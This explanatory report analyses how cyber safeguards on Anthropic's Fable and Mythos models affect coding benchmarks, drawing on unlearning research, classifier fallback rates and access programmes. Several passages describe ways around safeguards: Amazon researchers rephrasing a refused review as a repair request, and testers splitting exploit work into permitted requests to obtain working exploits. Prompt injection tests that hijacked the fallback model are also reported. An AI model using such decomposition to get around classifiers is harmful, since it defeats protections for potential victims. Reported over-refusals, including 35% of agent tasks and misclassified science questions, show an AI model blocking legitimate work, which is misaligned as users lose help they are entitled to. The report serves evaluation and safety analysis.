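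The main difficulty, according to the researchers' summary, is that "targeted and retained code share computational patterns". A loop in the unwanted code may work the same way as loops in thousands of other programs, so suppressing the pattern could harm the model's ability to write all of them. Several of the 14 methods the researchers used for comparison suppressed the unwanted code but greatly lowered scores on programming tests.

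UNBIND did much better. It reduced reproduction of the unwanted code by 97% to 99%, measured by the overlap between the model's output and the original. After steering, the models solved at most two fewer of the 164 problems in HumanEval+, which asks for short functions, and at most six fewer of the 378 in MBPP+, a similar test.

This is the best evidence that a developer can suppress something in a coding model without making it much worse at writing code. However, the models forgot specific pieces of text, not a skill. A model can stop reproducing one sorting function and still know how to sort a list. A model that had lost the skill of finding flaws would have to fail to find them in code it had never seen, whereas UNBIND aimed to keep the model performing well on everything outside the forget set.

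UNBIND also resembles a classifier in many ways, including the trade-off in choosing a threshold. Anthropic could in principle switch such a system on for Fable and off for Mythos, since the weights would stay the same. But the programmer might not notice a wrong intervention, just as they might not notice the gibberish from RMU.

### Whether the ability comes back

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of research up to mid-2026, ask whether unlearning removes knowledge or only stops the model from expressing it. They distinguish three degrees of success:

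- Behavioural suppression: the model no longer gives the answer to ordinary questions.
- Representation-level attenuation: the traces of the knowledge inside the model are weaker.
- True forgetting: the model is equivalent to one trained from the start without the forget set.

The review concludes that no method it covers achieves true forgetting, which it describes as the minimum for a meaningful defence against hazardous knowledge. It also warns that tests such as WMDP are good at detecting suppression but cannot certify that knowledge is gone.

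Further training often brings a suppressed ability back. For *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025), Sondej, Yang and colleagues ran hundreds of small experiments, in many of which they tried to make language models forget how to write Python. Almost all the methods seemed to work at first, but retraining typically restored the skill immediately. The researchers then developed a method that changes a weight only when the change helps the model both forget the target skill and keep its other abilities. By their measure, it resisted retraining 40% better than the previous best method.

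This is one of the few experiments on unlearning a coding skill, but its task was much easier than fixing Fable would be. The retain set was Wikipedia text, so the models had to lose Python and keep English. A developer fixing Fable would have to remove one use of Python, finding security bugs, and keep the others.

Fable's users cannot retrain it, so this kind of recovery is mainly a danger for open-weight models or stolen weights. But an attacker who can only send prompts is still a threat. Shankar and colleagues think behavioural suppression is enough against casual attempts to extract knowledge, but not against someone who searches systematically for a prompt that works. Easley and Farquhar do not guarantee that LIRA removes dangerous knowledge completely, and say it may only stop the model from expressing it.

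The developer could also bring the ability back by accident. Sondej and colleagues cite studies in which hidden knowledge returned after training that was not meant to restore it. If Mythos Preview became good at building exploits because it became better at programming, a developer who removed the exploit-building skill and kept improving the model's programming might have to remove that skill again.

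### Why security questions are a poor test

WMDP-cyber tests what a model knows about security, but finding a flaw in unfamiliar code depends mostly on reasoning. A model could work out the flaw in the `echo` function without knowing about Heartbleed or any other attack. An unlearning method could therefore reduce the WMDP-cyber score to chance and leave the ability to find such flaws almost intact.

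A model can also answer many of the questions correctly without being able to do the work. Gemma 2 9B originally answered 58% of them correctly, but a small model from 2024 is very unlikely to find serious flaws in a large modern program.

The tests of the models' remaining coding ability have a similar weakness. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ involve writing short, self-contained functions, while a coding agent has to read a large project, change several files and run tests. Both benchmarks also check only whether code works, so they could miss a loss of security knowledge, as Kabanov's results suggest.

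In a better experiment, the forget set would contain sessions in which a model turns a known crash into a working exploit, and the retain set would contain sessions in which it finds, repairs and tests flaws. The researchers would then test the model on building new exploits and on realistic programming, including security repairs. The example of Opus 4.6 suggests that the model might do fairly well.

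Even complete success would probably not have satisfied officials in June, because the retain set would preserve the model's ability to help with test scripts like those in Amazon's report. To remove that ability, a developer would have to move such scripts to the forget set, which would conflict directly with preserving ordinary debugging. Moussouris's argument is most convincing on this point.

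### Anthropic's experiment with Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic has tried something like this on a commercial model. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, it said that the model's cyber capabilities were less advanced than those of Mythos Preview and that "during its training we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". The company did not say which capabilities it targeted, what method it used or how well the method worked. The Decoder reported this as deliberate throttling, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic made.

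The table gives some idea of the result by comparing published scores for Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The programming scores come from Noqta's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.7 with Record 64.3% SWE-bench Pro Score* (2026) and the security scores from Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, which summarises Anthropic's system card.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (realistic programming tasks) | 53.4% | 64.3% |
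| Cybench (security puzzles) | 96% | 96% |
| CyberGym (reproducing a known flaw from a description) | 74% | 73% |
| Firefox, complete exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Firefox, partial exploit | 22.8% | 45.2% |

Opus 4.7 was much better at programming than Opus 4.6 but no better at reproducing known flaws. This would be surprising if the two skills always improved together, so Anthropic's efforts may have had some effect. Cybench provides little evidence either way because both models were already close to the maximum score. CyberGym is more informative because Mythos Preview's score of 83% shows that Opus 4.7 had room to improve.

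In the Firefox results, however, Opus 4.7 made partial progress towards an exploit about twice as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic later reported a lower figure for Opus 4.7, 35.2%, which is still well above Opus 4.6's. Whatever Anthropic did in training did not stop the model from getting better at the early stages of building an exploit.

The comparison also has no control. To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to train a second Opus 4.7 without the efforts to reduce its security ability, then compare the two models on security and programming. It may have done so privately, but it has published no such result. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether the efforts kept the CyberGym score down, or whether they made the model slightly worse at programming than it would otherwise have been.

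Any effect did not last into the next version. Opus 4.8, released six weeks later, scored 78.8% on CyberGym with its safeguards off. It built a complete Firefox exploit in 8.8% of attempts, compared with 1.2% for Opus 4.7. On ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 points for steps towards a working exploit, the average rose from 3.66 to 5.45 in one of the two set-ups. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 does not mention another attempt to reduce cyber ability. The company may have stopped trying, or the reduction may have been too weak to withstand further improvement.

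Anthropic released even Opus 4.7 with classifiers that block prohibited and high-risk cyber requests, rather than relying on the reduction. In the launch post, it presented the model as a trial of these safeguards before it released models as capable as Mythos more broadly, which it did in June with Fable.

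## What the safeguards cost in measured coding performance

Anthropic used classifiers rather than changing Fable's weights, so the public loses coding performance only when a classifier fires. In the June system card, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Fable scores about as well as Mythos when the classifiers don't fire and about as well as Opus 4.8 when they do. The overall loss therefore depends on how often they fire during programming and how much worse Opus 4.8 is than Mythos at it.

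### Scores at the June launch

A wiki called jc-aiwiki, which summarises the system card, gives scores for all three models on three programming tests. The SWE-bench tests measure whether a model can resolve problems in real software projects, and Terminal-Bench measures whether it can complete tasks by typing commands.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
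| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

The classifiers lowered scores on the SWE-bench tests by half a point at most. On Terminal-Bench, they seem to have lowered the score by 3.7 points, which is most of Mythos's lead over Opus.

A block lowers performance more when the task is hard. FrontierCode grades a model's changes to open-source projects on whether they work and how well they are written. Anthropic reports that Fable scored 46.3% and Opus 34.3% on the benchmark's main set of tasks. On a harder subset, Fable scored 29.3% and Opus 13.4%.

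Anthropic gave no Fable score for ProgramBench, a test in which a model receives a compiled program and must write source code that behaves the same way. Fable's cyber classifiers blocked that kind of work.

Outside testers had to decide how to score a blocked request. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, counted the answers Opus gave in Fable's place. About 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, went to Opus, mostly science questions. Fable still came first with a score of 64.9, four points ahead of Opus, according to *Behold Mythos!*, from the publisher of The Batch.

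On Vals AI's overall index, Fable scored 75.14% when Opus answered the blocked requests and 74.92% when every refusal counted as a failure. The difference was much larger on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Fable's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. Correct answers from Opus must account for that difference, so the classifiers blocked at least 37% of the questions.

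The safeguards interfered more with Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks that an AI agent carries out alone. Its evaluators reported that Fable refused about 35% of the tasks and that the classifiers misclassified science questions as cybersecurity or biology. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable completed itself and 17.6% on those Opus took over.

None of these outside results measures programming alone. They look much worse than Anthropic's figure of fallback in under 5% of sessions, which *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* from Forrester repeats. But that figure averages over all users, while testers choose difficult tasks in science and engineering.

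### Scores after the July classifier

The best before-and-after test of programming comes from the company Mercor, which runs the APEX-SWE benchmark. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that after its return, Fable solved 54.8% of the tasks on the first attempt, roughly 10 percentage points less than in June. It still ranked first, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 45.3%.

Nearly all of the loss came from debugging. The benchmark has a part called Integration, which tests building, and a part called Observability, in which the model diagnoses faults from the kind of records running software produces.

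| APEX-SWE | June | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | 61.33% | 59.33% | −2.0 |
| Observability | 69.67% | 50.33% | −19.3 |

Mercor also repeated APEX-Agents, a test of professional work outside programming, and Fable's score barely changed, from 43.6% in June to 43.3% in July. This makes it unlikely that Fable had become worse in general, or that a change in Mercor's set-up had lowered every score.

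BridgeBench, another coding benchmark, recorded a much larger fall, from 86.2 to 25.9 in debugging. Only 3 of its 12 TypeScript tasks reached Fable, and BridgeBench scored the other nine as zero. The blogger paddo (2026) writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that users had sworn the returning Fable was "dumber", and that the BridgeBench rerun showed the weights were the same and a classifier was diverting the hardest tasks.

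Blocking alone could explain the fall from 86.2 to 25.9. If every blocked task scores zero and Fable does as well as before on the rest, about 30% of the work still reached Fable, which is close to 3 tasks in 12. But twelve tasks are too few to show how often the classifier interrupts debugging in general.

On Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Fable's results were mostly flat. Voters judge whatever answer they receive, even if it comes from Opus, and they ask about many things besides debugging.

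A fourth result has no June figure for comparison. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported scores on 7 July for a test that checks whether code works and is well designed. Fable met both standards on 29.1% of tasks and Opus on 25.0%. Fable's lead was larger on tasks that involved designing and building a new feature, at 45.0% to 33.3%. Ehrenberg doesn't explain how the test treated blocked requests, but Fable could hardly have led by so much if Opus had done most of the building. This agrees with Mercor's finding that the July classifier mainly affected diagnosis.

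### Why the results differ so much

BridgeBench's 60-point drop and Mercor's 10-point drop measure different things. Scoring a blocked task as zero measures how much of the work Fable, the stronger model, is allowed to do, while scoring the fallback model's answer measures the quality of what the user receives.

Mercor's method is more realistic for someone using Anthropic's own apps, because Opus answers automatically there. BridgeBench's is more realistic for a developer who calls Fable through the API without a fallback.

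When the fallback does answer, the combined score is a weighted average:

```
composite = (1 − f) × full model + f × fallback
```

Here f is the share of tasks that go to the fallback model. If Opus had scored 70 on BridgeBench's debugging tasks (an invented figure), then with nine tasks in twelve going to Opus, the overall score would have been 0.25 × 86.2 + 0.75 × 70, or about 74. The same blocks would then have lowered the score by 12 points instead of 60.

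The formula also explains why the June classifiers barely affected the Intelligence Index. Opus was only about four points behind, so sending 8% of the tasks to it would lower the score by about a third of a point.

### How many APEX-SWE tasks went to Opus

Mercor doesn't say how often Opus took over, but the formula gives an estimate. The two parts of APEX-SWE average 65.5% for June and 54.8% for July, and Opus scored 45.3%:

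```
54.8 = (1 − f) × 65.5 + f × 45.3
f = (65.5 − 54.8) / (65.5 − 45.3) ≈ 0.53
```

About half the tasks went to Opus, if the formula's assumptions hold. These tasks were probably concentrated in debugging. If Opus did equally well on both parts of the test, the scores imply that it took over about one in eight Integration tasks and four in five Observability tasks.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

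- The blocked tasks were typical. If they were ones on which Fable's lead over Opus was 40 points rather than 20, blocking only 27% of the tasks would produce the same fall.
- The June classifiers blocked nothing. If they did block some tasks, 53% is the share of the tasks that had reached Fable in June and no longer did in July.
- One model did each task from start to finish. In practice Opus may take over halfway through, and it could do better or worse than it would have done from the beginning.
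- Mercor scored the answers from Opus. Its description suggests this, but if it scored blocked tasks as zero, only about 16% of them need have been blocked.

The first assumption can be badly wrong. Applied to the June scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the formula implies that Opus did 70% of the tasks. More likely, the classifiers blocked fewer tasks, on which Mythos was much better than Opus, or chance widened the gap.

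Published fallback rates vary greatly with the task and the unit counted, so they don't settle how much the safeguards reduce coding performance. The table includes two later tests of Fable 5.1 from Anthropic's system card of 1 September. Toolathlon tests office and data work with many software tools, and the ProgramBench figures come from a version in which one or more agents rebuild each program.

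| Test | Version | Share blocked or sent to a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions, by Anthropic's count | Fable 5, June | Under 5% of sessions |
| Intelligence Index | Fable 5, June | About 8% of tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam | Fable 5, June | About 35% of tasks |
| BridgeBench, TypeScript debugging | Fable 5, July | 9 of 12 tasks |
| Toolathlon | Fable 5.1 | About 5% of attempts |
| ProgramBench | Fable 5.1 | 72% of attempts, but under 1% of turns |

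The ProgramBench row shows that a single rate can be misleading. A turn is one step of the agent's work, and a long attempt has many turns. The fallback was used at some point in most attempts but did almost none of the work. Similarly, an estimate that half the APEX-SWE tasks "went to Opus" could mean that Opus did only part of the work on more than half of them.

Agents' Last Exam is the only one of these tests with enough published scores to check the formula against a reported rate. Fable's pass rate was 22.8% on the tasks it did alone, 17.6% on the diverted ones, and 22.0% combined. These scores imply that Opus was involved in about 15% of the tasks, but the reported rate is 35%. The calculation doesn't assume that the diverted tasks are typical, because each group has its own score. The evaluators must have counted the 35% differently or calculated the scores from different sets of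 tasks. Either way, APEX-SWE's implied rate of one half is best treated as a rough estimate.

### Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on the same test

Comparing June with July is imperfect because other things could have changed in between. Testing Fable and Mythos side by side is a cleaner comparison, since they have the same weights. Anthropic did this in September with version 5.1, using Terminal-Bench 4.0, a new edition of the benchmark. Its 66 tasks emphasize subjects such as computational biology, physics simulation, formal proofs and making graphics chips run faster.

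Both versions ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at the highest effort setting. Mythos 5.1 attempted each task 10 times and Fable 5.1 15 times. Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%, so the safeguards apparently lowered the score by 5.1 points, or about 8%.

In a launch-page footnote quoted by paddo, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" intervened. This is Anthropic's clearest admission that its cyber filter lowers scores on work that is mostly not about security. The word "earlier" suggests that the company ran the test with safeguards it has since replaced. If so, the released Fable 5.1 may lose less than 5 points.

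paddo concludes from the list of subjects that the test has "no cyber in it", and that the whole loss fell on work the safeguards were never meant to touch. That goes a little too far. Anthropic names subjects the test emphasises, not the subject of every task, and a few of the 66 could involve security. But even if some do, Anthropic itself calls the safeguards imprecise.

The size of the 5-point gap is also uncertain. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about ten points. On the previous version, Mythos 5 scored 45% and Fable 5 scored 42%, a smaller gap in the same direction that could easily be chance. Together with Anthropic's explanation, these results make a real loss likely.

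The share of Terminal-Bench tasks affected cannot be calculated without a score for Opus 4.8. It was about 8% if Opus solved none of the tasks it took over and they were otherwise typical, and higher if Opus solved some of them.

Elsewhere in the same system card, Anthropic scores blocked attempts differently, so readers have to check the notes for each test to see how the safeguards affected the result. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard, Fable 5.1 got zero whenever the safeguards intervened. On Toolathlon, a fallback completed all or part of 11 of the 324 attempts, and Anthropic counted four more as failures because a classifier had ended them. Those four failures lowered the score by at most 1.2 points.

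Anthropic does not appear to have published the same comparison for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out in November.

### A fallback that is easier to hijack

Coding scores also don't measure whether a safeguard has made a model more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a file or web page that an agent reads. For example, a comment might tell the agent to send passwords to a stranger. An agent that obeys can do real damage, so a programmer needs a model that both ignores such instructions and writes good code.

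Anthropic reported prompt injection tests of Fable 5.1 with the fallback switched on, as users would experience it. The security company Gray Swan ran a benchmark of known attacks and supplied two automated attackers that targeted Anthropic's models in programming tasks. Anthropic itself tested attacks on agents that use a web browser. The table shows results without Anthropic's extra filters for detecting injections. The figures marked "about" in the last two columns are calculated from Anthropic's totals.

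| Test | Share that went to a fallback | Attack success on the fallback | Attack success on Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | 23% | 0.06% | 0.07% |
| Coding attacker | 95% | 9.77% | 0 of 369 |
| Stronger coding attacker | About 64% | About 89% | 0 of 2,826 |
| Web browsing | 16% | About 12% | About 1% |

The fallback made no difference against known attacks. But for both coding attackers, every successful attack succeeded on a response from Opus 4.8. In web browsing, 21 of the 29 successful attacks happened after a fallback, 20 with Opus 4.8 and one with Opus 5, the fallback model for biology.

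The last two columns don't compare identical attacks, because the classifiers determined which requests Fable answered. They may have diverted the more dangerous requests and left Fable with the easy ones. Still, if Fable had been as vulnerable as Opus to the first coding attacker, about 36 of its 369 answers should have gone wrong, and none did. Fable 5.1 did worse against that attacker than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, which Anthropic attributes almost entirely to the fallback.

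paddo points out the irony that the requests that look riskiest go to the model that resists attack least. He concedes that these were adversarial tests, in which the classifier was supposed to fire. The worry for an ordinary programmer is a false positive. If the classifier mistakes harmless debugging for an attack, Opus 4.8 takes over the project, including any hostile text in its files.

These attackers also had two advantages that real ones usually lack: they had practised on the same 40 scenarios they were tested on, and they got 200 attempts at each. Anthropic's injection filters lowered the first coding attacker's overall success rate from 9.26% to 2.05% and the stronger one's from 56.87% to 12.80%. In the browser test, no attack succeeded with Anthropic's full set of protections on. The company says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

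Anthropic found a milder version of the same problem in its general tests of behaviour. Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks behaved slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. The fallback models are less capable, so their help is less useful to someone with bad intentions.

### Moussouris's verdict in July

Moussouris had warned in June that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she writes, "That is exactly what happened." She cites Anthropic's admission of extra blocks in routine coding and debugging, which she calls the daily work of defence. She adds that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos and so will have to use the fallback.

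The measurements support her on debugging. Mercor's Observability score fell by 19 points, and most of BridgeBench's TypeScript tasks never reached Fable. Observability is also fairly close to what defenders do after an incident, when they use a system's records to work out what went wrong.

The numbers support her much less on coding in general. The Integration score fell by only 2 points, and Fable remained well ahead of Opus at building new features. Fable's loss on APEX-SWE as a whole was large, but it still solved 9.5 percentage points more of the tasks than Opus 4.8. A defender with access only to the public models was worse off than in the three days before the shutdown, but still better off than if Anthropic had never released Fable.

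The fallback also limits the damage in a way Moussouris doesn't discuss. As long as Opus answers, a blocked user should get roughly the help that Anthropic's best public model gave in early June. This helps little on hard problems, where the models differ most, and not at all when a developer's program receives only a refusal.

But her claim is about defenders, and none of the July tests measured security repairs separately. Performance on those repairs could well drop more than in ordinary debugging, because the classifier was aimed at a request to fix vulnerable code. A fair test would have Fable, with its safeguards on, and Mythos patch the same known vulnerabilities and write regression tests for them.

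Moussouris also complains that the guardrails waste computing power. Mercor found that Fable used about 6% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) on APEX-Agents after its return, but that figure excludes the computing the classifiers need, and APEX-Agents isn't a programming test.

Her position had softened a little since June. She now accepted that some guardrails could stay, and wanted Anthropic to drop only those that most often hinder defenders and add heavily to computing costs. She was objecting to where Anthropic set the limits, so she might accept a classifier that makes fewer mistakes.

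Joseph Perla, who founded a company that directs requests to different AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

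## How the cost has been lowered since July 2026

Fable interrupts programmers much less often than it did in July 2026. Anthropic has released two new versions since then, and reports that each had about 60% fewer cyber blocks than the one before. It achieved this partly by making the classifier more accurate and partly by allowing users to search source code for vulnerabilities, which it used to block. It has also let more people apply for looser safeguards. Announcements tend to present the first two changes together as a fall in false positives, but only the greater accuracy shows that a developer can block a behaviour while disrupting other users less.

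### How far the blocks have fallen

The September figure below comes from *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's launch post for that version. Pogorelec reports the November figures, which come from the company's early testing. Anthropic announced the biology figure in August.

| Comparison | What Anthropic measured | Reported fall |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 (September) | Cyber interventions per session in Claude Code | About 60% |
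| Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 (November) | Cyber blocks in Claude Code and two other products | About 60% |
| Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 (November) | All blocks in the same three products | About 55% |
| Fable 5 before and after an update (August) | Biology fallbacks | About 85% |

If the two cyber figures can be combined, 16% of Fable 5's cyber blocks remain (0.4 × 0.4). They may not combine exactly, because one counts interventions per session in a single product and the other counts blocks across three products. The starting point is also unclear, because the launch post compares Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", while the system card compares it with Fable 5 at launch, which could mean June, before the extra classifier was added. All these figures are relative, so a programmer can't tell from them how many sessions still have a block.

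The July results on APEX-SWE allow a rough estimate of how such a fall in blocks could affect the score. Opus 4.8 appears to have taken over about half the tasks in July, which lowered the score by about 10 points. If 84% of those blocks had disappeared evenly across the tasks, Opus would have taken over about 8% of them and the loss would have been under 2 points. The real loss could easily be larger, because the remaining blocks are probably concentrated in the debugging that most resembles security work.

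Fallback rates on Gray Swan's prompt injection tests also fell, but unevenly. On the benchmark of known attacks, paddo gives a rate of 60% for Fable 5 and 23% for Fable 5.1. Against the first automated coding attacker, the rate fell only from 99% to 95%, while Opus 5's rate was 57%. Many of these fallbacks may have been correct, but the figures suggest that a user whose work looks like an attack from the start has gained much less than the average user.

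Each remaining block may also hurt a programmer's work more than it did in July, because Fable has improved a great deal while its fallback model has stayed the same. Fable 5.2 still sends cyber requests to Opus 4.8, as Fable 5 did in June. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored nearly 14 points higher than Fable 5.

A programmer whose project keeps triggering the classifier may now do better to choose Opus 5 from the start than to use Fable and fall back to Opus 4.8 halfway through. Anthropic released Opus 5 between Fable's return and the launch of Fable 5.1. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5's cyber safeguards intervene less often than Fable 5's, and it scored 70% on CursorBench 3.2, a coding test, compared with 70.5% for Fable 5. It also cost about half as much per task. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 3.5 points lower than Fable 5.1.

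### What greater accuracy contributed

The best evidence that the classifier itself improved is a test of defensive coding in the Fable 5.1 system card. Anthropic sampled cyber-related sessions from users of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, which involved tasks such as secure coding, patching known vulnerabilities and responding to break-ins. Fable 5.1's classifier blocked far fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did.

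Anthropic already meant to allow all these tasks in July, so it cannot have achieved this result just by redefining them as acceptable. A looser threshold could explain the result, but it should also have made attacks easier, and testing found little sign of that. When Anthropic repeated its test with an automated attacker, Fable 5.1 was about as hard to break as Fable 5. Outside testers at 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing they could turn into a weapon.

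The test is limited because a language model labeled which sessions were defensive, and it may make some of the same mistakes as the classifier. The sessions also came from people using weaker models, who may make simpler requests. Fable 5.1 still blocked more defensive coding than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

Even this improvement was partly a result of the new rule on vulnerabilities. Anthropic says its revised policy helped reduce false positives on defensive coding, which makes sense. In July the classifier had to distinguish fixing a known flaw from finding an unknown one, which involve many of the same steps. Under the new rule it mainly has to distinguish finding a flaw from exploiting it, and those differ much more in what the model writes. An easier distinction leads to fewer mistakes, even if the classifier hasn't otherwise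 improved.

The November reduction may have come more from improved accuracy. Pogorelec mentions no further change in the rules and reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. But the company could also have narrowed the safety margin. Either change would reduce the total number of blocks, so we can't use that total to tell them apart.

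Biology is a similar case. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, describes the August update as "a rewrite, not a removal". The safeguards now allow questions about symptoms and lab results but still block virology and toxicology. Narrowing the block was easier here than in cybersecurity, because a question about a blood test doesn't look much like a question about growing a virus.

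### The September rule change

Since 1 September, Fable has allowed anyone to search source code, the text that programmers write, for vulnerabilities. It still diverts penetration testing (attacking a system with permission, to test it), exploit generation and searches for vulnerabilities in binaries. A binary is a file of machine instructions that is very hard for people to read. Companies often compile source code into a binary before they ship a program.

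Anthropic wrote that its new safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before" and attributed part of the drop to this change, without saying how much. Its definition of a false positive excludes intended blocks. In July it intended to block searches for vulnerabilities that other models could not easily find, so those blocks were not false positives by its own definition. Choosing to allow such searches would reduce the number of blocks even if the classifier were no better at telling requests apart.

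The stated reason for the new rule is that searching source code favours defenders, while searching binaries favours attackers. A company normally has the source code of its own products, but an outside attacker often has only the binary. Anthropic had already argued in July that defenders gain more than attackers when someone finds and responsibly discloses a flaw.

The new rule is much easier to apply because a classifier can usually distinguish source code from binaries. In effect, Anthropic uses file type as a clue to who owns the program.

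Access to source code is a useful but unreliable clue that someone is a defender. Anyone can download the source code of Linux, Firefox or OpenSSL, so an attacker can ask Fable to search the software that much of the internet depends on. An attacker who has stolen a company's private code can do the same. The rule against searching binaries also hinders defenders who don't have the source code, such as a hospital that wants to check a device it has bought. Anthropic blocks these searches even though it accepts that some people have innocent reasons for them.

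Allowing these searches on Fable may have added little to what the public could already do, because Opus 5 had allowed them since its release. In OSS-Fuzz, a test in which a model has to find a flaw in open-source software and start building an exploit, Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of attempts and Opus 5 in 79.4%. Mythos 5.1 was much better at the later steps, gaining control over what the program did next on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. On this evidence, the September rule allows Fable to find flaws, which it did no better than Opus 5, and still restricts building exploits, where it had a lead. Anthropic does not give this as its reason.

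Anthropic also concluded in the system card that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no uplift over Opus 4.8, because its classifiers intervened consistently in every cyber test. That conclusion is reasonable for exploits, since all four tests involve writing one or at least the beginnings of one. But the tests provide little evidence about searching source code for bugs, where the classifiers no longer intervene.

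### What the new rule means for the June dispute

The published rules now allow both the security review that Fable refused in June and the repair request that Amazon's researchers used to get around the refusal. They also seem to allow much of what followed. For the Fable 5.1 launch, Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 24 scenarios, each with one file of code containing a known vulnerability. The attacker got Fable to identify the vulnerabilities and, in some scenarios, to write inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic noted that its current policy permits this and that the attacker never got a working exploit.

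This is very close to what Amazon's report is said to contain. By September, Anthropic intended the public version to do most of what had led the government to force Fable offline in June. The company did not explain in its launch post what had happened to the July classifier aimed at Amazon's technique.

The change supports Moussouris on the main point, that a developer could not remove this behaviour without harming defensive work, because Anthropic reduced the harm partly by no longer trying to remove it. The fall in blocks since July is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can stop a model from finding flaws without affecting ordinary coding. It is better evidence for the more modest claim that a classifier can let people find and fix flaws while stopping most attempts to exploit them.

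Sacks could reply that a guardrail still keeps the public from using Mythos's most dangerous skills, and that this was what the government cared about. The tests mostly support that too, but they also show a drawback of the new rule. The security firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities, and never got a complete one from Fable alone. In ten sessions, however, its testers split the job into requests that the rules allow, including requests for fixes and the tests that check them. In four of those sessions, they got a working exploit by having a weaker model supply the most dangerous steps.

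Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help, but it gives no results to support this. If that is true, these attackers gained little or nothing from the looser rule. The testers also had to do a lot of manual work, and each successful approach was specific to its task.

### Checking people instead of requests

For high-risk work such as exploit development, Anthropic now relies mainly on its Cyber Verification Program, which checks applicants outside the conversation and then relaxes the cyber safeguards on their accounts.

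The programme was much narrower at first. Anthropic's application form from April, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations that didn't let Anthropic keep their data. In July the programme covered only Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, so an approved defender still could not use Mythos through it. Since 6 October it has included Mythos and offered three levels of access. The table shows the terms Anthropic listed in early December.

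| Level | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether suspected vulnerabilities are real | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 people | None |

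Mythos is therefore no longer only for large companies. An independent researcher or the maintainer of a small open-source project can apply for Defense Access with an ordinary paid plan. That partly answers Moussouris's complaint in July that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos. But Anthropic still restricts what approved users can do with the model. Defense Access does not cover exploit development, every level prohibits activities such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, and Anthropic warns that its classifiers may block work it has approved.

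Anthropic asks for more evidence when the risk is higher. An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration testing firm applying for Red Team Access can show an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without either must be at least a year old, have two certified testers and supply recent proof of its work. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government review each organisation together.

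Applicants also have to secure their accounts, because an attacker who stole an approved login would get the looser safeguards. From 15 December, even Defense Access requires a login method that resists phishing, and users can no longer rely on long-lived API keys, the passwords that let software use the model.

Some defenders will still fail to qualify. Anthropic wrote on an earlier version of the programme's page, from October, that it considers the laws of the country where an organisation works and whether someone could force the organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A security firm needs a separate approval before it can use the model on a client's systems.

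Vetting helps only the people Anthropic approves, not every programmer as a better classifier does. But it can allow work that no classifier could safely allow for everyone, such as developing exploits for authorised tests.

### What Anthropic keeps

Members of the programme normally have to let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. This is an obstacle for companies that have promised their customers not to share data or that want to protect valuable code. But organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme for internal work without Anthropic keeping any of their data.

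Anthropic also plans to offer Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system in which a company stores the data in cloud infrastructure it controls. The company's own staff would normally review anything the system flags. This would keep the code from Anthropic, but the company would have to judge whether its own employees were misusing the model. As of early December the system was not yet generally available, and it is for eligible organisations rather than individual developers.

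### Findings without direct access

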